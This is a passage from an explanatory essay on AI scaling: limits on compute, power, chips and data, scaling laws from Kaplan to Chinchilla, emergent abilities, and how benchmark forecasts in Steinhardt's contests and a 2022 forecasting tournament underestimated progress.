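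They argued that, in theory, compute should rise at least with the fourth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error. Deep networks do well when they have more parameters than training examples, so parameters have to grow along with the data. The compute needed for training depends on the product of the two, so it grows with the square of the data. Error falls at best with the inverse square root of the data, so halving it takes at least four times as much data and 16 times as much compute.

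The published results used far more compute than this minimum. On ImageNet, compute rose with about the ninth power of performance (95% interval 7 to 13.9), so halving the error took about 500 times as much. Measured by hardware use, the exponent was about 14 on ImageNet and around 50 for three of the other tasks. The researchers then extrapolated to lower error rates using both a power law and an exponential, because the two fitted the data about equally well.

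| Task | Error in 2020 | Target | Extra compute, power law | Extra compute, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling images (ImageNet) | 11.5% | 5% | 10⁵ times | 10¹³ times |
| Answering questions on a passage | 4.6% | 2% | 10² times | 10¹⁰ times |
| Finding objects in images | 46.7% | 30% | 10⁹ times | 10¹⁴ times |
| English–French translation | 54.4% | 30% | 10¹¹ times | 10¹⁸ times |
| Finding names in text | 6.5% | 2% | 10³⁰ times | 10⁶⁹ times |

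The spread between the last two columns is a reason to distrust any single figure. Even the ImageNet entry depends heavily on the exponent. An exponent of 14 gives about 100,000 times more compute, while an exponent of 9 gives about 1,800 times more. With an exponent of 14, reaching a 5% error rate would have cost about $100 billion on 2020 hardware. Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to pay that, and predicted that progress would stall unless methods became dramatically more efficient.

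ImageNet error did fall slowly after that. CoCa, a model that Google researchers published in 2022, reached 9.0%, an improvement that would take about 30 times more compute under the power law with exponent 14. The broader warning, that computing limits would soon hold the field back, has been less accurate. The largest training runs of 2025 used more than a thousand times the compute of GPT-3, and four companies now spend $100 billion on capital projects in less than two months. The money goes largely into general models, which can earn revenue whether or not they set a record on any of these five tests.

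### Power, chips, data and delay to 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated the limits on four inputs and compared each with the trend in training compute. If training compute kept growing 4-fold a year, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, about as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2.

| Limit | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
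|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million, in units of Nvidia's H100 | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay between chips | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 H100 chips that together needed about 27 megawatts. A 2030 training run that kept to the trend would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to be 4 times as energy-efficient by then, arithmetic with shorter numbers to save another factor of 2, and runs to last 3 times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times that of the Llama run, or 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together were drawing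 about 20 gigawatts on average. Epoch AI projected that the best-supplied American company could gather about 8 gigawatts across several sites, only about 2 gigawatts more than the run would need.

Chip production was limited less by making the silicon than by the supply of fast memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor. Because a model should grow in proportion to its training text, 30 times more text allows 30 times more parameters and so 900 times more compute. The last limit is latency. A network has to process its batches of data one after another, and each takes time to pass through all the layers and between chips. Larger batches help only up to a point. Epoch AI judged latency a distant constraint and expected power to become the limiting factor first, then chips.

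Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, though the low ends of its ranges for power, chips and data all fall below that figure. The computing cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI did not try to forecast investment in any depth. A 2025 Epoch AI paper, as reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, projected that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts if trends held, and identified power as the likely constraint.

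### Where the inputs stood in late 2026

So far the construction of data centres and chips has kept pace. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when xAI opened its Colossus cluster in Tennessee. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

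That second rate is only half the 5-fold yearly growth in the largest training runs. Training runs can outpace chip supply for a while by lasting longer or by taking a larger share of the world's chips. There was room for a larger share in 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of global AI compute. But a share that doubles every year goes from 25% to 100% in two years. Training also competes with paying customers for compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for the tokens that models produce was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

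Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta has risen faster than the companies planned. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a scoreboard of quarterly results, counted more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' plans for 2026 rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. According to Fitzgerald, Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion only because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

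### Why the dates tend to come too early

Forecasts that an input will run out usually assume that each unit of progress will keep needing as much of it, but gains in algorithmic efficiency let a model reach the same performance with less compute. For language models, Ho and colleagues (2024), whose estimate Villalobos and colleagues used, found that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold. The 95% interval is 0.1 to 0.8 orders of magnitude, or 1.3-fold to 6.3-fold. Over five years, the central rate reduces the compute needed by a factor of 100, with an interval of about 3 to 10,000. Thompson and colleagues similarly found in their ImageNet data that three years of better methods were worth about a tenfold increase in compute.

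These rates are easy to misuse because they measure how quickly the resources needed to match an existing result fall. Thompson and colleagues warned that better methods might do less to improve the best results. No one knows how much of the saving comes from needing less data rather than less compute. Still, even the low end of the range pushes a crossing date back, and the 2022 text forecast left efficiency out of its central estimate.

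Developers also replace a scarce input with a more plentiful one. When curated text ran short, they turned to filtered web pages and repeated passes over the same text. If one site cannot get enough electricity, a company can spread a training run over several. Developers can also use compute to generate synthetic data in place of human text, and Epoch AI tried to estimate how much compute this would take. When a model reasons step by step, its answers take about 10 times as much compute to produce and are as good as those of a model trained with 10 times the compute. A developer could therefore use today's model to write training text good enough for a successor 10 times larger, and writing it would take about as much compute as training the successor. By this estimate, running out of human text would double the compute needed but would not stop progress. Epoch AI called the idea very speculative,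 and in 2024 nobody had shown it to work for pretraining at the largest scale.

Budgets are the hardest input to forecast, because they depend on what people expect AI to achieve. Thompson and colleagues could reasonably call $100 billion prohibitive in 2020. Each round of better models then persuaded investors to pay for a larger one, so optimism about scaling helped to fund it. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) noted that professional analysts had also consistently underestimated AI capital spending. The four largest spenders are now set to exceed that $500 billion by more than $200 billion.

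Some forecasts have erred in the opposite direction. The 2018 compute trend broke well before the limits that Carey, Lohn and Musser had calculated for it.

### When a limit does bind

Money may be the input closest to its limit, since no other input can replace it. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent $496.7 billion on property and equipment, 93% more than a year before, according to the Turkish business report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Their operating cash flow grew by 24%, to $498 billion, so this spending used almost all of it. A year earlier, they had $144 billion left over.

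The companies have kept spending by borrowing and selling securities. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon was minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Alphabet, Google's parent, planned to sell $85 billion of securities. Its shares fell by a record amount on 29 October, losing nearly $500 billion in value, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026). Further growth in spending depends more on outside lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds faster than a company changes its own budget. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that the trends will probably continue, but it lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why they might not.

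Growth could also slow without any input running out, because larger clusters take longer to build. xAI built Colossus, which draws about 300 megawatts, in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as typical for a cluster of that size and up to three for one ten times larger. Meta's Hyperion, at over 1.5 gigawatts, will take four or five years. If a company waits to see what one generation of models earns before it orders the next cluster, longer construction lengthens the doubling time. Data-centre capacity is still doubling every seven months, but that reflects projects that companies ordered a year or more ago.

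A shortage of text matters little while compute grows 5-fold a year, but it would matter a good deal more if spending levelled off at the same time, because the usual ways around it (synthetic data, reinforcement learning and the experiments that produce better algorithms) all use compute. The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, just as natural text runs out, so that an advance as large as that of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take 20 to 25 years. This forecast assumes that current models fall short of some crucial threshold by the time growth slows, and that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities already acquired in pretraining. If reinforcement learning can instead create general new abilities, the shortage of text matters much less.

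## Scaling laws: what more compute and data reliably buy

The dates at which text, power or money might run out matter only if more input keeps lowering a model's error, which is the second link in the argument. Since 2017 researchers have tested this by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitting scaling laws to their loss. The fits are very smooth, and they show that each further improvement takes much more data and compute than the last.

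### Loss and power laws

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 10% gives 2.30, and certainty gives 0. An average loss of 3 on held-out text means that the correct token typically had a probability of about 5%, and an average loss of 2 means about 14%.

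The loss cannot fall to zero, because people's writing is not entirely predictable. Many words could reasonably follow "she opened the", so even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability among them. Its remaining loss is the entropy of the text, which is the lowest loss any model can reach.

A power law has the form L = k·x^(−α), where L is the loss, x is an input such as compute, and k and α are constants. Taking logarithms gives log L = log k − α·log x, which is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic. Multiplying the input by ten therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−α), whatever the starting value. Sun and colleagues had fitted a logarithmic curve to their image results, but a logarithm and a power law with a small exponent look much alike over a limited range, so their measurements don't settle which is right.

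### The same shape in four fields

Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu looked for power laws in translation, language modelling, image labelling and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They cut each training set into random subsets, each about twice the size of the one before, so that the largest was 100 to 1,000 times the smallest. For each subset, they searched for the network size and settings that gave the lowest error on held-out data, so their curves compare the best models they found at each amount of data. The search took about 50 years of GPU time.

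Error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four fields, but at very different rates. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the exponents.

| Task | Exponent | Fall in error from 10× the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% | 39,000× |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 19% | 1,600× |
| German–English translation | 0.128 | 26% | 220× |
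| Transcribing speech | 0.299 | 50% | 10× |
| Labelling images (top-1 error) | 0.309 | 51% | 9× |

The measures of error differ between tasks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But language modelling, where companies later spent the most on scale, gained the least from more data. Learning theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and nobody could explain why the measured ones were so much smaller.

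Better methods lowered the curves without making them steeper. Two different designs for predicting words had the same exponent to within 1%. Switching to a better training algorithm lowered the character model's loss by about 5% at every size and left the slope almost unchanged. Hestness and colleagues reported finding nothing that improved the exponent. Researchers could therefore compare designs on small datasets, which takes less compute, and expect the better one to stay ahead on large datasets.

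The power law applied only to the middle of the curve. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks did no better than random guessing. With enough data, error should level off because of wrong labels and ambiguity in the task, but the team saw this only in toy problems.

The smoothness of these lines may partly reflect tuning. On the largest subsets, error drifted above the trend. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign that their settings were wrong, and adjusting them usually closed a good part of the gap. They were probably right, but a real flattening would look the same at first, and tuning until the results returned to the trend would tend to hide it.

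### Parameters, data and compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did the same for transformers, and added model size and compute. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. They trained networks of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. They found three power laws, each of which holds when the other inputs are plentiful:

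- **Parameters (N):** L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076
- **Training tokens (D):** L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095
- **Compute (C, in petaflop/s-days):** L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

The third formula assumes the developer divides compute optimally between a larger network and more text. It fitted the results across eight orders of magnitude of compute, and the trend showed no sign of bending at the largest amounts.

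The network's shape mattered little. A transformer with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network did matter, because LSTMs, an older design, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but did worse on later ones. Loss on books, Wikipedia and other text that the models had not trained on fell in step with loss on the training source.

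Under the compute formula, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The formula gives a loss of about 2.7 for a training run of one petaflop/s-day and about 1.8 for one of 3,600 petaflop/s-days, roughly the size of GPT-3's. If compute grows 5-fold a year, as it has since 2020, and nothing else improves, the loss falls by about 8% a year and halves in eight to nine years.

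### Poor but predictable

The philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that AI leaders such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei credit scaling laws with starting the rapid progress of recent years, even though the laws describe very steep diminishing returns. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required rises with the 20th power of accuracy, the data with the 11th and the parameters with the 13th. Computer scientists seldom call a problem tractable when the resources it requires grow this fast.

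Ord thought the charts hid this. Their horizontal axes cover many factors of ten and their vertical axes only about half a factor of ten, but the plotting software stretched both so that the line runs from corner to corner. Any power law plotted this way would look the same. Each major GPT model also used about 70 times as much compute as the one before it, and people would ordinarily expect a visible improvement from 70 times the resources.

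Algorithmic efficiency helps less with this problem than its growth suggests. Ord used an estimate that better methods cut the compute required to about a third each year. They lower the whole compute curve by that factor without changing its steepness, as the Baidu team had found for better network designs.

The companies scaled up anyway because the largest experiments were still so cheap that a large company could afford to spend thousands of times more, and the possible reward, a system able to do much of the work that people do, was enormous. Even a small improvement in loss might make a product valuable enough to justify the extra spending. Ord concluded that the laws prove "poor but predictable scaling".

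The forum post *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series* interprets Ord as saying that progress will soon hit a wall unless AI speeds up research or someone finds a new kind of scaling. Ord's essay supports a weaker claim, because under a power law the measured quantity keeps improving for as long as someone pays the growing cost.

### Chinchilla and the wrong exponent

Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to divide a compute budget. If operations are counted as OpenAI counted them for AlexNet, training compute is roughly C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger network and more text.

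In the team's fits, the part of the loss that came from stopping training early shrank quickly as training went on, while the part that came from the network's limited size shrank slowly. Reaching a given loss with the least compute therefore meant training a bigger network and stopping while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. They estimated that the best model size N and amount of text D grew with compute C as N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would then build a network about 5.4 times larger and train it on about 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data".

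Developers accordingly made models much larger while training them on similar amounts of data. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes eight sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind also trained Gopher (280 billion parameters) on 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained MT-NLG (530 billion) on 270 billion.

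Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that these networks were much too large for the text they had trained on. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best division in three ways:

1. They trained each size of network for four different lengths, and for each amount of compute picked out the run with the lowest loss.
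2. They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the size of the network within each, and found the bottom of the resulting U-shaped curve.
3. They fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

In three estimates, the best model size grew with compute to the power of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's estimate of 0.73. Model size and the amount of training text should therefore grow at about the same rate, and with ten times the compute, both should be roughly three times as large.

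The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, the team's estimate of the entropy of the text. The second term is the loss due to a network of limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited training text.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a new model, Chinchilla, using about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The middle rows of the table apply the formula to both models. MMLU is a set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects.

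| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss due to limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss (sum before rounding) | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from a shortage of text, which a larger network could not fix. According to the formula, a run with the right balance of model size and text would have matched Gopher's loss with about a quarter of its compute. Chinchilla was also smaller, so it took less compute to run.

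Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher came from changes other than the ratio of parameters to data. The team also changed the training algorithm, the numerical precision and the mixture of text, and in a small test with 680 million parameters, the new algorithm and precision alone clearly beat the old ones. But the team had also tested the two rules directly at 10²¹ FLOP, with the same settings for both. Kaplan's rule called for 4.7 billion parameters and the team's for 2.9 billion, and the smaller network ended with the lower loss.

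### Why a good fit gave bad advice

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the mistake to two choices in the earlier experiments. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same length, about 130 billion tokens, and used the loss partway through as the result of a shorter run. Training normally changes the weights in large steps at first and ever smaller ones towards the end, and the small steps lower the loss considerably. The partway losses were measured while the steps were still large, so they made short training look worse than it was. As a result, the best network size seemed smaller than it really was for small compute budgets, and seemed to grow too fast as budgets increased.

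The other choice was to use small models. Most of Kaplan's were far smaller than Hoffmann's, many with under 100 million parameters, and the relationship between compute and the best model size curves slightly.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) offers a different explanation for why results from small models were misleading. Kaplan and colleagues did not count embedding parameters, the numbers a network uses to represent each token, which make up much of a small network but very little of a large one. The 2024 analysis took Hoffmann's formula as true, simulated 20 models with between 790 and 1.58 billion parameters, and counted parameters as Kaplan had. It recovered an exponent close to 0.73 without any difference in training schedules. If that is right, Kaplan's measurements were sound for the models he had, and the error was in extrapolating the slope to larger ones.

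A small error in an exponent matters more the further a rule is extrapolated. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules differed by a factor of 1.6 in model size. At Gopher's budget, nearly 600 times larger, Kaplan's rule gives almost 500 billion parameters and Hoffmann's first method gives 67 billion, a factor of about seven. Kaplan's rule also overstated the compute needed to reach a given loss. Developers who followed it used four times as much as necessary, so correcting it brought a one-time gain in algorithmic efficiency.

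### The floor

The irreducible term changes Ord's arithmetic. With the fitted exponents, the loss above the floor of 1.69 is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.154, provided the developer keeps model size and data in the best proportions. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of this avoidable loss, and halving it takes about 90 times the compute, rather than a million times. Both figures describe the same kind of progress, but the larger one measures loss from zero, which no model can reach, and the smaller one measures it from the floor.

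Ord noticed that the loss in Hoffmann's chart falls more slowly than a power law at large amounts of compute, and he took this as a sign that returns are even worse than Kaplan had found. But a floor, meaning a minimum that the loss cannot go below, produces this kind of bend by itself. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it could mean a significant improvement in a model's abilities. Neither total loss nor distance from the floor measures how much a given drop in loss helps a user.

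Nobody knows exactly where the floor is, because E comes from a fit and no model has come close enough to measure it. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it another way. Their rule increased the amount of training text only slowly as compute grew, so at some point the loss predicted from compute would fall below the lowest loss possible with that much text. This happens at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, though the scale could be off by a factor of ten. They concluded that their laws had to fail by that point, and guessed that the loss there might be the entropy of language.

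The teams used different collections of text and split them into tokens differently, so their losses are in different units, and the closeness of 1.7 and 1.69 does not show that their results agree. The crossing point is also now far behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used nearly 600 times that much compute.

### Outside the fitted range

A scaling law predicts loss fairly reliably for a particular recipe and kind of data, at scales not far beyond the models it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues found nearly the same exponents when they repeated the second method on a different collection of web text and on computer code, so advice about proportions carries over from one dataset to another. The constants don't carry over, because they depend on the text and how it is split into tokens.

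Methods that agree within the data can differ widely beyond it. For a model of 10 trillion parameters, Hoffmann's three methods give optimal training sets of 216 trillion, 292 trillion and 1,426 trillion tokens. The lower two are close to Epoch AI's estimate of all the good public text in existence, and the highest is nearly five times that estimate. Hoffmann's team had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla, and warned that the curvature in their results might mean even smaller networks were best at large compute budgets.

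More recent tests put rough numbers on the problem:

- *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula's errors inside and outside the range of the runs used to fit it. On two collections of training runs, the error far outside the range was about three and six times the error inside it. A new formula from the same work roughly halved the error inside the range on the first collection, but far outside the range it was barely better than the old one.
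- *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examines fits to runs that all used the same amount of text per parameter. When these fits had to predict the loss at other ratios, the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation on average and Kaplan's formula 50%.

The second result matters because a developer who always trains at the recommended ratio learns little about what would happen at another one.

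A theory could say when to trust the formulas, but there isn't one yet. Kaplan and colleagues called the relationships with model size and compute "especially mysterious" and admitted that without a theory it was hard to know when they would hold. Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason why loss falls as a power law as unclear. (Cross-entropy is the technical name for the loss used here.)

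### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

Believers in scaling wanted to predict more than loss. In "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020), the best-known defence of the idea, Gwern argued that a simple network design, made ever larger and trained on enough varied data, would develop increasingly sophisticated behaviour because that is the easiest way to predict the data well.

Text suited this idea because people can write down almost any intellectual problem. Understanding the subject helps in predicting the next token of a proof, a contract or a chess commentary. According to Ord, most AI researchers before 2020 looked for better network designs and thought it simplistic to expect scale alone to supply every part of intelligence.

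GPT-3 was a test of scaling that changed many minds. All ten members of Kaplan's team worked on it, and its largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as any model in their scaling experiments. Its eight sizes were trained on the same amount of text but span a 1,400-fold range of parameters, so comparing them shows the effect of model size. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with size. It rose fastest in the few-shot setting, where the prompt includes a handful of worked examples. GPT-2 had shown little ability to learn a task from its prompt. On some tasks GPT-3 beat systems trained specially for them, but not on SuperGLUE and SQuAD2, two well-known tests of language understanding.

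*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities had come merely from a larger model and more data, and that several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. GPT-3 confirmed that gains continued across a hundredfold increase in size, which many people had doubted. It could not show how far the gains would go, and the step from "much better than GPT-2" to "nearly enough for general intelligence" still rested on extrapolation.

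Gwern's review two years later makes the same case with more data. "The curves have not bent", he wrote, and he complained that scaling was still a minority view among researchers. He also made predictions for the next two years and later graded many of them. Some held up well, including that computer-generated music would arrive and that letting models reason in steps before answering would bring large gains. He said his most important mistake was expecting large companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their best models directly, a prediction that the release of ChatGPT contradicted.

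Gwern also predicted that scaling alone would stop the largest vision networks from being fooled by adversarial examples (pictures altered slightly to produce a wrong answer). By 2025 he had marked the prediction unproven, partly because researchers had turned to smaller models and dropped the question.

### What a lower loss leaves open

Kaplan and colleagues had written that it would be important to find out whether lower loss leads to better performance on tasks that people care about. They also warned that smooth progress in loss might conceal abrupt changes in ability, just as smooth growth in the whole economy doesn't show which inventions lie behind it.

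Gwern suggested why the average loss might conceal large changes in ability. Knowing facts helps a model predict many tokens, so training pushes it to memorise facts first. Correct reasoning decides the next token only occasionally, so it lowers the average loss little even once the model has learned it. If he is right, the most important abilities could arrive during a small, unremarkable decline in loss. That is encouraging for people who expect more from scaling, but it also means they cannot use the loss curve to predict when those abilities will arrive. Whether some abilities really do emerge suddenly is a separate dispute, which depends partly on how researchers score the benchmarks.

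Chinchilla shows how uneven the connection between lower loss and better performance can be. It had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text that the team compared, including a collection of mathematics problems. It also beat Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and on 58 of 62 tasks in BIG-bench, another large collection of tests. But it did worse on four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics (32% to Gopher's 37%), and it produced toxic text at about the same rate as Gopher.

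## Benchmark forecasts that were too low

The third link in the argument, that lower error brings abilities, is harder to forecast than the second because no established formula converts a predicted loss into a test score. Since 2021, several groups have asked people to predict benchmark scores and later checked the predictions. Most predictions for language models were too low, some by a very wide margin, but one group of enthusiasts made quite accurate forecasts for 2025.

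### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) accepted that scaling predictably improves performance on many tasks, but they described some abilities that do not follow this pattern. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By that definition, extrapolating the performance of smaller models cannot predict an emergent ability. They asked whether further scaling might bring more abilities.

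Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, of Stanford University, replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A metric that gives credit only for a fully correct answer can make steady improvement look sudden. When they rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models with a metric that gives partial credit, the jump became a smooth rise. They also made vision networks appear to gain abilities suddenly through their choice of metric.

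Suppose an answer takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and the marker gives credit only if all ten are right. The model's score is then p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Success on the ten-step answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

On a test of 100 questions, the model in the top row will usually get none right, so it appears to lack the ability. Suppose each new model is ten percentage points more accurate on each step. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the first three models' scores will predict about 4% for the fourth and 5% for the fifth, but the true scores are 10.7% and 34.9%. An exponential curve fitted to the same three scores gives about 16% and 86%, which is too high. The forecaster could easily have extrapolated accuracy per step,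 but only after measuring it.

This is a good explanation of why a graph can jump while the model improves gradually, but it doesn't make the jump easy to forecast. Researchers usually find the smooth measure after the jump, and they would have to choose it beforehand to make a forecast. They would also need to know how fast accuracy per step rises with compute, which the scaling laws for loss don't give. The jump also matters to users. Someone who needs a correct ten-step answer will find a model that succeeds nine times in ten much more useful than one that succeeds one time in ten. Accuracy can also change when someone finds a better way to use the same model, which a curve fitted to model size can't predict.

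### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. One was MATH, a set of free-response problems from mathematics contests, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The others were MMLU, a video task called Something Something v2, and adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a program can correctly label images altered to fool it.

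*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. The forecasters had predicted 12.7% on MATH, but the best system scored 50.3%. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat faster than they had expected on the video task and somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10.

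Steinhardt at first thought the MATH forecasts were too optimistic. The forecast scores were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so the 2022 result almost reached the level forecast for 2025. He thought most machine learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters, though he had no recorded predictions to confirm this. At least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless dataset because its problems were so far beyond what models could do.

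Bad luck made the miss larger. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model that appeared on the day the forecasts closed. But even with a deadline one day earlier, the forecasts would have proved too low within a year, since the 2021 forecast for mid-2023 was 21% and the best score by then was 69.6%.

Steinhardt also checked whether the forecasters had been careless or unskilled. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, for a separate forecast of MATH performance in 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, who published his own predictions, had thought a score as high as 50.3% even less likely than the Hypermind crowd had.

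Some forecasters did better in the next round. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with the results. The MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had slightly overestimated it, and the MMLU score was at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly missed MMLU again, although their forecasts closed a month later than his. Their median for MMLU had been 72.5% in July, when Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two published models would give 74.2%. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored 86.4%.

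These comparisons also depend on which tools the rules allow. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code reached 84.3% on MATH. The contest did not allow calculators, because many of the problems become easy if a program can try a thousand answers.

### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI or nuclear weapons, or superforecasters, who had been among the most accurate in earlier contests on world affairs. They argued with one another and could revise their forecasts.

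By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages. The last row is about AI achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which happened in July 2025.

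| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Experts may have had better information. Steinhardt noted that in the first stage of the tournament, superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH accuracy in 2024 was only 55%, because they had not anticipated Minerva, while some experts may have known of its result in time. A year later, Metaculus forecasters gave about a 25% chance that MATH accuracy would exceed the superforecasters' final 95th percentile.

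The same generation of language models produced the results in all four rows, so a forecaster who underestimated that one development would have been wrong on every row. The participants were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and about how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

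### Forecasts for 2025 and later

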